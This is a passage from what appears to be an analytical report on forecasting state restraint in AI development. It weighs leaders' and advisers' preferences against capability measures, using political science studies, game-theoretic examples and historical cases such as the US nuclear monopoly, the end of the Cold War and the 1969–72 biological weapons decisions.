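The top row comes closest to restraint from attack, and its result doesn't support the leader-centred view, but it is weak evidence against it because the method measures only an average. Suppose half of a country's possible leaders would each have a 10% chance of starting a war in a given year, and the other half would never start one. If chance decides who succeeds a murdered leader, the average risk is 5% before and after the killing, even though the choice of leader matters a great deal. The sample is also small. If new wars began in about 5% of cases, a comparison of 59 deaths with 192 failed attempts would have a margin of error of more than six percentage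 points, so it could easily miss a doubling of the risk.

Jones and Olken also found that killing an autocrat made a move to democracy 13 percentage points more likely, while killing a democratic leader made no difference to the country's institutions. Individual autocrats may therefore have more discretion than elected leaders. If that is also true in foreign policy, leaders' preferences would matter more for forecasting China's behaviour than America's.

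A different approach is to ask which kinds of leader fight more. Michael Horowitz, Allan Stam and Cali Ellis, in *Why Leaders Fight* (2015), coded the backgrounds of more than 2,400 leaders from the same period. Leaders who had served in the military without seeing combat were more likely to start armed confrontations, as were former rebels. Forecasters can use this information from a leader's first day in office. But the pattern doesn't prove that the background caused the behaviour, since countries with dangerous neighbours may be more likely to choose soldiers as leaders. The data also cover armed confrontations, so they are of little help in predicting restraint in AI development. Matthew Fuhrmann and Horowitz studied a closer parallel in 2015 and found that former rebels were more likely to pursue nuclear weapons.

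### Advisers may matter more than the leader

Presidents and general secretaries rarely decide alone. *The Role of Advisors* (Jost, Kertzer and colleagues, 2025) points out that leaders depend on advisers for information and analysis, but also design the process that limits their advisers' influence.

Tyler Jost, Joshua Kertzer, Eric Min and Robert Schub, the political scientists who wrote that chapter, have also tested how much advisers matter. They collected records of 2,685 meetings in which American presidents discussed foreign policy between 1947 and 1988. They estimated how hawkish each of the 1,134 participants was from biographical facts, such as party, education and combat experience, and from Cold War surveys of officials with similar backgrounds. The estimates therefore didn't depend on what a participant had recommended.

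The meetings produced 950 decisions about adversaries: 702 were conflictual, ranging from verbal threats to the use of force, and 248 were cooperative. The expected number of conflictual decisions was more than three times as high with the most hawkish set of advisers as with the most dovish. The analysis controlled for the subject of the meeting and for American capabilities, as measured by the Composite Index. The president's own hawkishness had no consistent effect, although a sample of eight presidents is too small to be conclusive.

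A president who already wants a confrontation might invite hawks to meetings. To check for this, the study looked at the most senior officials month by month rather than at who attended meetings, and hawkish teams were still associated with more armed disputes. Presidents also did not just appoint people who shared their views, since differences between administrations accounted for only 4% to 18% of the variation in hawkishness. Officials were not randomly assigned, but this is the best evidence that an analyst could know the capability gap and the leader's views and still predict badly.

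The result may not apply to Beijing. The team expects advisers to have less influence where a leader can punish those who disagree, especially in regimes built around one person. An analyst studying such a regime would have fewer people to model but less evidence, because the regime keeps its meetings secret and its officials have reason to hide their opinions.

### What a model of elite preferences contains

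To forecast restraint from elite preferences, an analyst has to specify who takes part in the decision, how each person ranks the possible outcomes, what each believes, how the group settles disagreements, and who might replace its members. Power transition theory reduces much of this to a single judgement about the elite's "satisfaction".

The earlier race between two level states shows what each of these adds. In that game, holding back was the better choice if t, the perceived chance that the rival would do the same, was above 5/D, where D measures how bad a disaster would be. Suppose five officials have these views:

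| Official | D | t needed (5/D) | Own estimate of t | Preferred choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| President | 10 | 0.50 | 0.60 | Hold back |
| Finance minister | 20 | 0.25 | 0.35 | Hold back |
| Foreign minister | 8 | 0.625 | 0.70 | Hold back |
| Intelligence chief | 10 | 0.50 | 0.30 | Race |
| Defence minister | 4 | 1.25 | 0.70 | Race |

The state holds back if the president decides alone or the majority rules, but it races if slowing down requires everyone's agreement. If someone with the defence minister's views replaces the foreign minister, a majority then favours racing, but a president who decides alone still holds back.

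The intelligence chief fears a disaster as much as the president does, and disagrees only about what the rival will do. Better evidence of the rival's restraint could therefore change the chief's mind, but not that of the defence minister, who would race even if certain that the rival would hold back. If a report of secret Chinese or American training runs lowered everyone's estimate of t by 0.15, all five would want to race. The two states' capabilities remain equal in all these cases.

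Analysts can estimate a leader's preferences and beliefs from biographies, speeches, and writings that predate the leader's time in office. Jacques Hymans takes this approach to restraint in developing nuclear weapons. In *The Psychology of Nuclear Proliferation*, he argues that the decision to acquire a bomb depends on how a leader conceives of the nation's identity. In his account, the leaders most likely to want a bomb both fear an outside enemy and take great pride in what their nation can do. Because many countries could build a bomb but have not, he treats leaders who want one as unusual.

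Other researchers ask experts to score each official's position, influence and interest in an issue, then use the scores to calculate where the bargaining will end. This approach's forecasting record is best considered alongside that of the capability models. For AI, experts may also have to score company executives, because companies build the AI systems.

### The structuralist reply

Structuralists, who explain state behaviour by the distribution of power, think most of this effort is wasted. Kenneth Waltz, in *Theory of International Politics* (1979), compares states to firms in a market. A shop owner may be generous or greedy, but one who keeps selling below cost goes out of business, so the survivors end up behaving alike. States that neglect their security suffer for it and others learn from their mistakes, so leaders with very different preferences adopt similar policies.

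Structuralists can point to much of the evidence above. Presidents' hawkishness didn't predict American decisions, killing leaders didn't affect whether new wars began, and neither Kennedy nor Johnson bombed China. An analyst who ignored leaders would have predicted these outcomes nearly as well.

But competition disciplines states slowly, and states can survive large errors. The United States fought for years in Vietnam and remained the world's strongest country. Waltz himself said his theory describes the pressures on all states and does not explain what a particular state will do at a particular time, which is what a forecaster wants to know. States also need repeated rounds of competition to learn from their mistakes, and there might be no second round if AI gave one state a decisive strategic advantage within a few years. Waltz's argument is therefore almost no help in predicting restraint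 in use.

John Mearsheimer, by contrast, argues in *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001) that governments must prepare for what a rival could do, because they can never be certain of each other's intentions and trusting the wrong rival could be fatal. Sebastian Rosato, in *The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers* (2015), examines the clues that other scholars recommend, including a state's ideology, arms policy and membership of international institutions. He concludes that none allows great powers to be confident about each other's present intentions, and that future intentions are even harder to judge. One reason, according to Schub's *Informing the Leader*, is that analysts can often observe the number, posture and location of an adversary's forces, but find its domestic politics harder to assess.

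If Mearsheimer is right, an analyst doesn't need to know a state's true preferences, because its rivals can't respond to them. A peaceful China would face the same American suspicion as an aggressive one, and would have the same reasons to arm.

The step from uncertainty to assuming the worst is weak. In one of the earlier preventive war examples, attacking was rational only if leaders were at least 81% confident that the rival's programme would succeed, so lowering their estimate from 90% to 70% would have prevented an attack even though they would still have been uncertain. Governments seem to act on such estimates. Britain could do far more nuclear damage to the United States than North Korea could, yet American leaders worry much more about North Korea.

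The argument that intentions change is harder to answer, but it applies more to long-term forecasts. Most of the people who will make the decisions next year are already in office, and few of them will still be there in twenty years. Elite preferences are therefore more useful for forecasting the next two years of AI development than for forecasting the balance of power in 2050.

Structuralists also object that preferences inferred from behaviour cannot explain that behaviour, a circularity that also affects measures of satisfaction. Whitlark and the researchers who study advisers avoid this by using evidence from before the decision. But Whitlark knew what Kennedy had done when she interpreted his student thesis, which urged democracies to prepare early. That advice is compatible with bombing China, enlarging the army or forming closer alliances. In a stricter test, readers would predict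 the decision from such documents without knowing who wrote them or what happened later.

Structuralists can't avoid preferences entirely, since Mearsheimer, like the balance-of-power theorists, assumes that states want to survive. Complexity gives them a better reason to resist more detailed models, because an analyst with an 80% chance of being right about each of the five inputs, independently of the others, gets all five right only about a third of the time.

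### Whether a government can prove that it will hold back

If outsiders can't observe preferences, a government could try to reveal them by doing something that an aggressive government would not do. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask whether the United States could use such signals to convince rivals that it would not threaten their survival, even if AI gave it a decisive strategic advantage. The United States would be promising restraint in how it used AI, to make rivals less likely to attack before it gained the advantage.

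In Patell and Guest's basic model, the American government is either restrained or aggressive, and only its leaders know which. It sends a signal, and the rival then decides whether to attack. If the rival doesn't attack, the United States gains the advantage and chooses whether to exploit it. Suppose a preventive war would lower each side's payoff by 20. Exploiting the advantage would lower the rival's payoff by 100. It would raise an aggressive American government's payoff by 100 and leave a restrained one's unchanged.

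A government ties its hands when it arranges to suffer a penalty for breaking a promise, for example by making a public pledge that it expects voters and allies to punish it for breaking. If an aggressive government gains 100 from breaking the pledge and the penalty is 30, it would make the pledge, wait, and then break it for a net gain of 70. The penalty has to reach 100 to stop it. At that level both kinds of government make the pledge and keep it, so the rival is safe but still doesn't know which kind it faces. An analyst could then predict restraint without knowing the government's preferences, provided the penalty was certain and large enough.

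A sunk cost is one that a government incurs immediately and cannot recover, whatever it does later. In this case, accepting such a cost does not prove that a government is sincere, though people often assume it does. A restrained government would give up as much as 20 to avoid the war. An aggressive government would give up as much as 120, because it would avoid the same war and then gain 100. It would therefore match any sacrifice a restrained government was willing to make.

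Patell and Guest think advanced AI makes all such signals harder to believe, for two reasons. The first, which they call the power shift problem, is that a state may become so powerful that the penalties for breaking its promises no longer matter to it. If AI greatly enlarged the American economy, a financial penalty that looks enormous today could become trivial. Allies might be unable to punish a country that had outgrown them, and American voters might not mind a broken promise to an adversary if they gained from it.

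A state's aims may also change, which Patell and Guest call the type shift problem. New leaders may take office, and current ones may become more ambitious once domination looks achievable. In the example, the rival would attack if it put the chance of an aggressive government above 20%, since 0.2 × 100 equals the cost of war. Suppose the American advantage would last through three changes of government, each with a 10% chance of bringing in an aggressive one. The chance of at least one aggressive government would be 27%, which is above the 20% threshold, so the rival might attack even if it were certain that the current leaders were restrained.

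These difficulties shrink if the rival doubts that the United States would gain a decisive advantage. If it saw only a 50% chance of that, it would attack only if it put the chance of aggression above 40%. A signal that lowered its estimate from 45% to 35% would then be enough to prevent an attack. Patell and Guest consider this uncertainty more realistic, and conclude that a combination of individually weak measures could keep rivals below the threshold for attacking.

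Some of their proposals concern decision-makers. A president could appoint officials with a record of caution about using force, and Congress could require consultation before a first strike. Regular diplomacy could provide fresh evidence of a government's aims as they change. The United States could also keep many AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely, so that the host could seize or destroy them if Washington broke its promise. This penalty would not depend on voters or allies, but an aggressive government with powerful AI might try to take the chips back by force.

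Reassurance can also backfire. If the Pentagon announced special rules for weapons developed with AI, rivals might conclude that such weapons were nearly ready. Rivals may also misjudge who is in charge. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military researchers regarded the capabilities of Google DeepMind, a private company's laboratory, as an extension of American state power. A White House promise might not reassure people who think this way if the company contradicted it.

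### What leaders and intelligence services look at

Signalling models assume that the other side pays attention to costly actions. Keren Yarhi-Milo tested this in *Knowing the Adversary* (2014), using archival records of British assessments of Nazi Germany in the 1930s and American assessments of the Soviet Union under Jimmy Carter and Ronald Reagan. She found that leaders and intelligence services looked at different evidence, and that neither relied on costly signals in the way the models predict.

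Leaders gave most weight to vivid information, especially their own impressions from meeting the other side, and to evidence that fitted what they already believed. Neville Chamberlain came away from meeting Hitler in September 1938 thinking that Hitler would keep his word. Reagan's view of Soviet intentions softened as he got to know Mikhail Gorbachev, before the Soviet Union had made most of its largest concessions. Chamberlain's judgement was disastrous and Reagan's was largely right, so personal impressions aren't reliable evidence of what a rival wants, but they do help predict what the leader who holds them will do.

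Intelligence services mostly inferred an adversary's intentions from its military forces, which they had the staff and expertise to count. This is close to what Mearsheimer recommends, but it makes their judgements hard to use for adding preferences to a capability model. If an agency calls a rival aggressive because its arsenal is growing, an analyst who combines that judgement with a measure of the capability gap is counting the same evidence twice.

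## Four cases of restraint that capabilities do not readily explain

Historians have an advantage over intelligence services because, once archives open, they can compare what a government could do with what its leaders wrote in private. In the four cases below, the best-known theories based on capabilities were poor guides to who would hold back.

| Case | Gap and trend | What a capability theory suggests | What happened |
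|---|---|---|---|
| United States and Soviet Union, 1945–49 | American nuclear monopoly that would eventually end | Preventive war theory: a strong American motive to attack first | No attack |
| Britain and the United States, about 1870–1905 | United States overtakes Britain and pulls away | Power transition theory: a raised risk of war | Britain gives way |
| Soviet Union and the West, 1985–91 | Soviet Union declines quickly | Preventive war theory: a Soviet motive to fight before it is too late | Soviet Union retreats |
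| United States and Soviet Union, 1969–72 | Roughly level in nuclear forces | Race models: similar states make similar choices | One gives up biological weapons, the other secretly builds more |

A theory may fail in these cases because leaders' preferences mattered, or only because the measure of capabilities was too crude.

### The American nuclear monopoly

Conditions from 1945 to 1949 were close to ideal for an American preventive war. Only the United States had nuclear weapons, American officials expected the Soviet Union to build them too, and Soviet forces could not strike back at American cities. American restraint is less puzzling for power transition theorists, because the American economy was still almost three times the size of the Soviet one in 1949.

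Some prominent people did favour an attack or the threat of one. They included Winston Churchill, the philosopher Bertrand Russell and General Leslie Groves, who had run the American atomic bomb project, according to George Quester's book *Nuclear Monopoly* (2000), which Blackwell reviews in *A-Bomb Monopoly and Centenary*. The historian Marc Trachtenberg argues that the impulse toward preventive war was much stronger in the Cold War than many scholars realised. In a discussion of his essays, *Roundtable, Volume IV, No. 1* (Jervis, Betts and colleagues, 2012), Betts praises Trachtenberg for admitting that the archives had proved his earlier view wrong, but two of the reviewers think he now goes a little too far.

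The idea also reached the White House through official channels. According to *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile 2000), a board that evaluated the 1946 atomic tests at Bikini concluded that only offensive measures would generally work as a defence against atomic attack. The Joint Chiefs of Staff agreed that the president should consider changing national strategy to allow a first strike. They bracketed the relevant paragraphs so that he would notice them, and told him that the decision was political. Under Whitlark's test, a leader considers force when he orders feasibility studies. By that test, this episode shows that President Truman's officers considered a preventive war, but not that Truman himself did.

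Quester examines many possible reasons for American restraint and concludes that a liberal democracy could not start a war of mass destruction in cold blood. *Historical Trends on Preemption* (2008), a study for the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, reaches a similar conclusion after weighing five explanations:

- American experts thought the Soviet bomb was further away than it was.
- The United States had few bombs.
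- Western armies were too weak to protect Europe if war broke out.
- Many people believed that bombing could not force an enemy to surrender.
- Americans did not see themselves as people who start wars.

The first explanation concerns beliefs. Leaders who expect a monopoly to last ten years have little reason to attack in its third year. The next three explanations concern capabilities, and the evidence for them is strong.

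*The Soviet Union versus the United States*, a history of the monopoly years, gives the number of American warheads as 2 in 1945, 9 in 1946, 13 in 1947, 50 in 1948 and 170 in 1949. Until mid-1948 only about 30 to 35 bombers could carry them. Ground crews could prepare two bombs a day, so preparing all 50 would have taken 25 days. When General Curtis LeMay took over the bomber force in late 1948 and ordered a practice attack, no crew hit its target. Even the war planners did not know how weak the force was. *Atomic Cowboys* (Battle, 2026) reports that the war plan called Broiler assumed at least 100 bombs, about twice as many as existed in June 1948.

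The Soviet Union could also have retaliated in Europe. The main American combat forces in Germany were two divisions, while the Soviet Union had 30 to 35 divisions in Eastern Europe and far more at home. American officials estimated in 1948 that Soviet forces could overrun continental Europe in about six months.

In May 1949 a military committee reported on what would happen if the United States dropped atomic bombs on seventy Soviet cities. It expected the attack to destroy 30% to 40% of Soviet industry, but thought it might also unite the population and make people more willing to fight. The committee concluded that the bombing would not defeat the Soviet Union (Holloway, *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962*). The Joint Chiefs assumed the same in the war plan they approved that December.

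This finding greatly weakens the case for a preventive war. In the earlier model, the disputed benefits totaled 10 and the discount factor was 0.9. Suppose the Soviet Union would have a 50% chance of winning a war once it had the bomb. If the American monopoly cut that chance to 10%, attacking would benefit the United States as long as the war's damage to each side was below about 1.8, or 18% of the disputed benefits. If the monopoly cut it only to 40%, the limit would fall to about 0.26, or less than 3%. A third world war would surely have done more damage than that.

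But leaders choose how many weapons to build, so a small arsenal may itself reflect their preferences. The Office of Net Assessment study asks why Truman's administration did not put more resources into making bombs if it wanted to keep the monopoly. According to Battle, Truman limited the 1950 military budget to about $15 billion, when the armed services had asked for $29 billion, because he feared that visible rearmament would provoke the Soviet Union into war. The shortage of bombs would have made an attack in 1947 difficult, but it does not explain why the government did so little to make one possible.

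The end of the monopoly offers a better test, because by then the United States had many more bombs. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949 and did not have enough plutonium for a third until 28 December. If the shortage of bombs had been the main obstacle, an attack should have looked more attractive in early 1950 than in 1946. Trachtenberg's article *A "Wasting Asset"* describes a good deal of interest in attacking between 1949 and 1954. In August 1950 the secretary of the navy, Francis Matthews, said in a speech that the country should be willing to start a war to compel peace. Soon after, General Orvil Anderson, the head of the Air War College, recommended a preventive war in an interview, and the air force's chief of staff removed him.

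Anderson's removal is better evidence of what the government wanted than Truman's memoirs, in which he wrote that "You don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace." Gentile thinks Truman was reading a later idea of deterrence back into the 1940s. In 1948 Truman told his defence secretary that he prayed he would never have to use the bomb again but would if necessary. He seems to have objected more to starting a war than to using nuclear weapons in one. Better measures of capability therefore explain most of the restraint before 1949, while American leaders' reluctance to start a war probably matters more afterwards.

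Russell's case shows that someone can change the policy he favors without changing his preferences. Before 1949 he wanted the United States to use its monopoly to stop the Soviet Union from getting the bomb, by war if necessary. Later he called for accommodation with the communist world. Quester thinks this may have been consistent, because Russell's main aim throughout was to prevent a war between two nuclear-armed sides. Once the Soviet Union had the bomb, threats against it could start the war he feared.

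### Soviet caution in the same years

Stalin took fewer risks in Europe and Asia than an analyst who compared only armies would have expected. He dropped his request for an occupation zone in Japan when Truman refused it, withdrew his troops from Iran in 1946, and stopped pressing Turkey for control of the Turkish Straits. Until 1947 he also told the French and Italian communist parties to work within coalition governments. His caution is much less puzzling if the comparison includes nuclear weapons, because Soviet leaders privately feared that the United States would use them in any war.

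The Berlin blockade is a less clear case. Stalin cut the land routes to the western half of the city in June 1948, a year before he had an atomic bomb. According to *The Soviet Union versus the United States*, he acted before he had one because the Western powers were about to create a West German state, which he saw as a serious threat. He then kept the confrontation limited. Soviet officers continued to help manage the air routes that Western planes used to supply the city, and didn't jam Western radar. When the airlift succeeded, he accepted defeat. The chapter acknowledges that there is little direct evidence that Soviet leaders considered a nuclear response when making decisions about Berlin.

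Holloway concludes that the American bomb made Soviet leaders more careful to avoid war but also less willing to compromise, because they did not want to look intimidated. Someone who predicted Soviet behaviour from the nuclear balance might therefore have expected the caution about war but not the reluctance to compromise.

Soviet caution is also consistent with more than one motive. Holloway thinks Stalin held back the communist parties because a revolution would have risked war with the West. Shifrinson, in *Rising Titans, Falling Giants* (2018), argues that Stalin wanted to support Britain as a possible partner against the United States. Larson, in *Rising Power Strategies toward Declining States*, rejects this explanation and thinks Stalin expected the West to respect his control of Poland in return. These motives would lead to different behaviour if Britain collapsed or the West began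 to interfere in Poland, but until then they would all lead to the same restraint.

### Britain and the rise of the United States

In 1895 the United States demanded that Britain submit a border dispute between Venezuela and British Guiana to arbitration, and Britain agreed the following year. In 1901 Britain gave up its treaty right to share control of any canal across Central America. It then withdrew most of its warships and garrisons from the region. Britain had become weaker relative to the United States, but it did not fight the Americans or try very hard to contain them.

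Measured by economic output, this case resembles Britain's rivalry with Germany less than it first appears. In Angus Maddison's historical estimates, Britain's economy was 75% as large as the American one in 1880 and 59% as large in 1900, so the two countries were no longer at parity by the 80% rule. Germany's economy was about 88% as large as Britain's in 1900. An analyst who used these figures and believed parity was dangerous would rightly have worried more about Germany. However, economists made such estimates decades later, so nobody could have used them to forecast at the time. The figures also leave out the British Empire.

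Kori Schake argues in *Safe Passage* (2017) that Britain gave way because the two countries had come to see each other as liberal states with shared values. *Beyond Theoretical Determinism* (2020), a review of four books on power transitions, finds this unconvincing because Schake does not show from British archives that shared values drove the decisions. Britain could also have given way to protect its economy, or because it judged that the disputes were not worth a war. A common language and culture cannot explain the change by themselves, since the two countries already shared them when they came close to war in 1861.

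Stacie Goddard's *When Right Makes Might* (2018) uses an earlier episode to argue that beliefs about a rising state matter. James Monroe, the American president from 1817 to 1825, expanded American territory much as his predecessors had, but he spoke abroad of law and free trade, and Britain became more accommodating. This change in rhetoric without a change in policy seems to support Goddard's argument, but Britain was also suffering a recession and widespread protests, so its leaders may have wanted an excuse to avoid a confrontation. To be reassured by what Monroe said abroad, they would also have had to ignore the more expansionist things he said to audiences at home.

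One explanation based on capabilities is distance. The disputes took place close to the United States and on the edge of Britain's security interests, so losing them did not threaten Britain's survival. The review questions whether this episode belongs in the study of power transitions, since great powers usually fight over leadership in the region where they live. Paul MacDonald and Joseph Parent's *Twilight of the Titans* (2018) supports the explanation based on capabilities, finding that declining states often reduce their commitments, especially when other powers can help to contain a rival.

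The German threat gave Britain a reason to bring its forces home, but it explains only some of the concessions. Britain accepted arbitration over Venezuela in 1896, two years before Germany passed the first of the laws that built its battle fleet. British naval planners then worried mainly about France and Russia. The German threat better explains the withdrawals after 1901. Britain's ability to resist the United States depended on how many ships it needed elsewhere, so an analyst needs to look at more than two countries.

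Distance also made Canada hard for Britain to defend. The Royal Navy could have attacked American ports, but the United States could raise a far larger army on the Canadian border than Britain could send across the Atlantic. By the 1890s British planners had little confidence that they could hold Canada. If British leaders thought they would lose it, much of their accommodation reflected weakness rather than restraint.

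The American side is more puzzling, because the United States did not invade Canada despite overwhelming local superiority and a history of expansion. This should surprise balance-of-power theorists who expect the stronger side to attack when it can. American leaders may have thought Canada was not worth a naval war, or they may not have wanted to rule several million unwilling people. The first explanation depends partly on capabilities and the second mainly on preferences.

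### The end of the Cold War

In 1985 the Composite Index still ranked the Soviet Union ahead of the United States, but the Soviet economy was far smaller and growing slowly. By most estimates, the Soviet Union spent at least 15% of its output on defence, compared with about 6% in the United States.

Nuclear weapons largely explain why the Soviet Union did not start a preventive war against the West, since in Powell's model no such war occurs when fighting would destroy half of what is in dispute. The Soviet arsenal also meant that a weaker Soviet Union did not have to fear invasion, because it could lose its allies in Eastern Europe and still deter an attack on its own territory.

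This doesn't explain why the Soviet Union gave up those allies without a fight. Soviet troops had crushed challenges to communist rule in Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968, but in 1989 Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, let the communist governments of Eastern Europe fall. He later accepted a united Germany in NATO, the American-led alliance. In early 1990 he still had more than 400,000 troops in East Germany, so he could at least have delayed unification or demanded more in return.

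In *Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War* (2000), Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth argue that economic decline pushed the Soviet Union toward retreat. They find that even many conservative officials accepted that the country could not sustain its old foreign policy. Evidence from before Gorbachev took office also supports their argument. In December 1981, when the Solidarity movement was challenging communist rule in Poland, Soviet leaders privately decided not to send in troops. They worried about Western sanctions and the cost of supporting Poland. But the Polish army then crushed the movement, so Soviet leaders never had to choose between invading Poland and losing it.

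The political scientist Robert English replied in 2002 that economic decline allowed several responses, and that Gorbachev and his advisers chose this one because they had come to reject hostility toward the West. The main evidence is that other Soviet leaders disagreed with Gorbachev. In August 1991 his vice-president, defence minister and head of the KGB, the security service, tried to overthrow him, although they faced the same economy and balance of forces. But they wanted above all to hold the Soviet Union together and did not plan to attack the West, which suggests that Gorbachev's personal aims mattered more for his treatment of Eastern Europe than for peace between the superpowers.

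Economic decline would probably have led any Soviet leader to cut spending and seek better relations with the West, but it doesn't explain why the Soviet retreat was so fast and complete. A forecaster in 1985 would have needed to know what Gorbachev wanted and that his views would become more radical after he took office, which is much harder to learn from a biography.

Historians also disagree about whether the United States showed restraint in using its advantage. Shifrinson relies mainly on capabilities to predict how restrained a rising state will be. He expects it to weaken a declining state that it does not need as a partner, cautiously while that state has strong armed forces and more aggressively once they weaken. He argues that American policy followed this pattern and became much more aggressive after the Berlin Wall fell in November 1989.

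Larson points out that much of his evidence comes from memos by officials below the president. She prefers the account of Philip Zelikow and Condoleezza Rice, who worked at the White House at the time. They describe President George H. W. Bush as trying to help Gorbachev succeed while securing agreements before Gorbachev lost power. Both accounts cover the same events, including American support for German unification within NATO. Scholars with access to many of the documents still disagree about whether the American government was restrained.

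### Biological weapons from 1969 to 1972

The fourth case most closely resembles a decision about whether to develop AI. In November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons and destroy its stocks. In 1972 both superpowers signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing, producing and stockpiling these weapons. The Soviet Union then secretly expanded its programme, partly through a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat.

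The two countries had similar numbers of intercontinental missiles, and both had long experience with biological weapons. An analyst who knew only this would have expected them to make the same choice. Each could deter a biological attack with nuclear weapons, so neither needed biological weapons to retaliate. Both also had reason to discourage smaller countries from acquiring a cheap weapon of mass destruction.

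Jonathan Tucker's *A Farewell to Germs* (2002) reconstructs the American decision. Nixon's advisers doubted that biological weapons were useful, because the weapons act slowly and their effects depend on the weather. Scientists such as the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson warned that American research would show poorer countries how to make such weapons. Nixon also faced public criticism over chemical weapons after an army nerve agent apparently killed thousands of sheep in Utah in 1968. The Joint Chiefs wanted to keep an offensive option, so officials who knew the same facts about capabilities wanted different policies.

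The Soviet decision is harder to reconstruct because Russia has kept most of the relevant records closed. Soviet biology had fallen behind after decades of political interference, and prominent scientists told the leadership that genetic engineering could produce new weapons. Ken Alibek, a senior official in the programme who later moved to the United States, wrote that he and his colleagues believed the Americans were still running a secret programme. If the leadership believed this too, its decision may have come from distrust rather than a preference for biological weapons.

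Comparing capabilities in more detail helps a little. The United States led in nuclear technology and biology, so it had more to gain from keeping cheap weapons out of other countries' hands, while the Soviet Union had more catching up to do. But a state that is behind in a field can also gain from a ban that stops its rival, especially if the rival has already stopped. The capability gap therefore gives a reason for either Soviet choice.

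Domestic institutions may explain part of the difference, even if both governments wanted the same things. Suppose a secret programme would bring each government a benefit of 10 and exposure would bring a loss of 40. Cheating is then worthwhile if the chance of exposure is below 25%. A country with a free press and a legislature that examines military spending might face a 50% chance, and a closed one might face only 10%. The first would keep to the treaty and the second would cheat, although both had the same capabilities and preferences. The convention did not provide for routine inspections, which could have made the risks more equal.

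This explains why the United States might have kept to the treaty, but not why Nixon gave up the weapons before the treaty existed. To explain that, an analyst would have needed to know how little Nixon and his advisers valued the weapons.

### Better measures and convenient ones

Restraint in several of these cases is less puzzling if the analyst replaces a broad index of capabilities with a more specific measure, such as the number of bombers that could carry an atomic bomb or the number of troops Britain could send to Canada. These measures are convincing when planners used the same information at the time. The report on seventy Soviet cities is strong evidence because military officers wrote it before the Soviet test and included its conclusion in their war plans.

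A researcher who already knows the outcome can keep looking for a measure of capabilities that fits it. In 1948 the United States led in economic output and nuclear weapons, while the Soviet Union had more troops and the advantage in Europe. If a researcher can choose among five independent measures, each with an even chance of matching the outcome by accident, at least one will match about 97% of the time. A theory that allows this choice would seem to explain almost everything but would be useless for forecasting.

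The hardest choices to explain through capabilities are the Soviet decision to give up control of Eastern Europe and the opposite American and Soviet choices about biological weapons. American restraint around 1950 is a weaker example, because a war would still have been extremely damaging. But when capabilities do not explain a choice, it does not follow that leaders' preferences do. The Soviet biological programme could have come from mistaken beliefs or from how easy it was to hide, and an analyst who had studied only the leaders' aims might have missed both.

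### Restraint that nobody records

Wars leave plenty of evidence, but a decision not to attack may leave only a secret memo, or no record at all if nobody suggested attacking. No standard data set lists the American decision not to invade Canada in 1903 as an event. Researchers can count the years two countries stayed at peace, but they usually can't tell in how many of those years one side had a real opportunity to attack and chose not to.

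Records of restraint can also be wrong. A 1975 list of countries that had given up biological weapons would probably have included the Soviet Union. In 1979, an anthrax outbreak near a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk killed at least 66 people, but the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, did not admit until 1992 that the military was responsible. A government could also falsely claim to have slowed its AI development, so testing a model against public promises would partly measure how well it predicts promises rather than restraint.

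Preventive wars may be under-recorded too. The Office of Net Assessment study argues that people forget preventive motives because they don't want to excuse dictators or admit that democracies plan to start wars. If so, the usual histories undercount both attacks with a preventive motive and cases where a state held back. Nobody knows which error is larger, so correcting them could raise or lower the estimated rate of restraint.

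Choosing only puzzling cases can also mislead. If a capability model correctly predicts 90 out of 100 decisions, a writer who picks four of the ten failures will make it look as if the model is always wrong. The same selection can make leaders' preferences look too important. If cautious leaders were in office in 80% of the cases of restraint, this would help a forecaster only if they were in office less often when states went to war. We can't check this with these four cases, because no great-power war broke out in any of them.

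Larger studies can have similar problems. The review *Beyond Theoretical Determinism* notes that almost none of the declining states in MacDonald and Parent's book feared for their immediate survival when they cut their commitments. Their restraint is therefore weak evidence of how a state that did would act. The review also objects that the book treats Britain as retrenching in 1908, although Britain's naval budget rose every year from 1906 until the First World War.

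To estimate how often states hold back, researchers need to include all the states that had an opportunity to act, whether or not they took it. They could list every government that saw a rival approaching a dangerous new weapon and had the means to attack, including the United States under Kennedy and Johnson, and only then check which ones attacked. The five peaceful overtakings in the 1860–1980 table are useful because they come from a list that also includes the overtakings that led to war. A similar list for restraint in development would be hard to compile, because it would have to include weapons that governments could have built but never started, and archives rarely contain records of programmes that nobody proposed.

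## How well capabilities and preferences have forecast conflict

A few puzzling cases can't show how often a theory is right, so researchers also have to test its predictions on many cases, preferably ones that weren't used to develop it. Political scientists have tested measures of capability this way, and the CIA tested a model of elites. These tests cover wars, disputes and policy decisions, so they are only indirect evidence about restraint in AI development.

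### Who wins a dispute

*Prediction, Proxies, and Power* (Carroll and Kenkel, 2019) tested how well the ratio of two states' scores on the Composite Index predicts the outcomes of militarised disputes, in which one state threatens, displays or uses force against another. The paper found the ratio "barely better than random guessing".

They then built a new predictor from the same data. They trained machine-learning models to find which combinations of the index's components were associated with winning, losing or a stalemate, instead of weighting the components equally. They merged the models' predictions into a single number, the Dispute Outcome Expectations score, which they report predicts outcomes an order of magnitude better than the ratio does.

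That is a large relative gain over a very weak starting point. If the ratio removed 1% of the error from guessing based only on how often each outcome occurs, a predictor ten times as good would still leave 90%. But the gain required no new information about leaders, so part of the ratio's poor record comes from how researchers combine the components, and its failure is not enough reason to give up on capabilities.

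Both measures predict who wins a dispute once it has begun, but not which states refrain from starting one. A measure can do much better at one of these tasks than at the other. Suppose 100 weak states each have a grievance against a strong neighbour. Ninety expect to lose and do nothing, while the other ten have some hidden advantage and win half of their disputes. The data would contain only those ten disputes, so power would seem to make no difference to who wins, even though the capability gap restrained the other ninety states.

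Carroll and Kenkel also used their score to repeat a 2008 study of when conflict is likely. Contrary to the original conclusions, they found the risk always highest when the state that benefits least from existing arrangements has a preponderance of power. This fits bargaining theory, which attributes conflict to a mismatch between what a state has and what it could take by force. It only partly fits power transition theory, which also expects the disadvantaged state to be the dangerous one but expects the risk to peak at parity. A forecaster would need to know the distribution of benefits as well as the power ratio to see this pattern.

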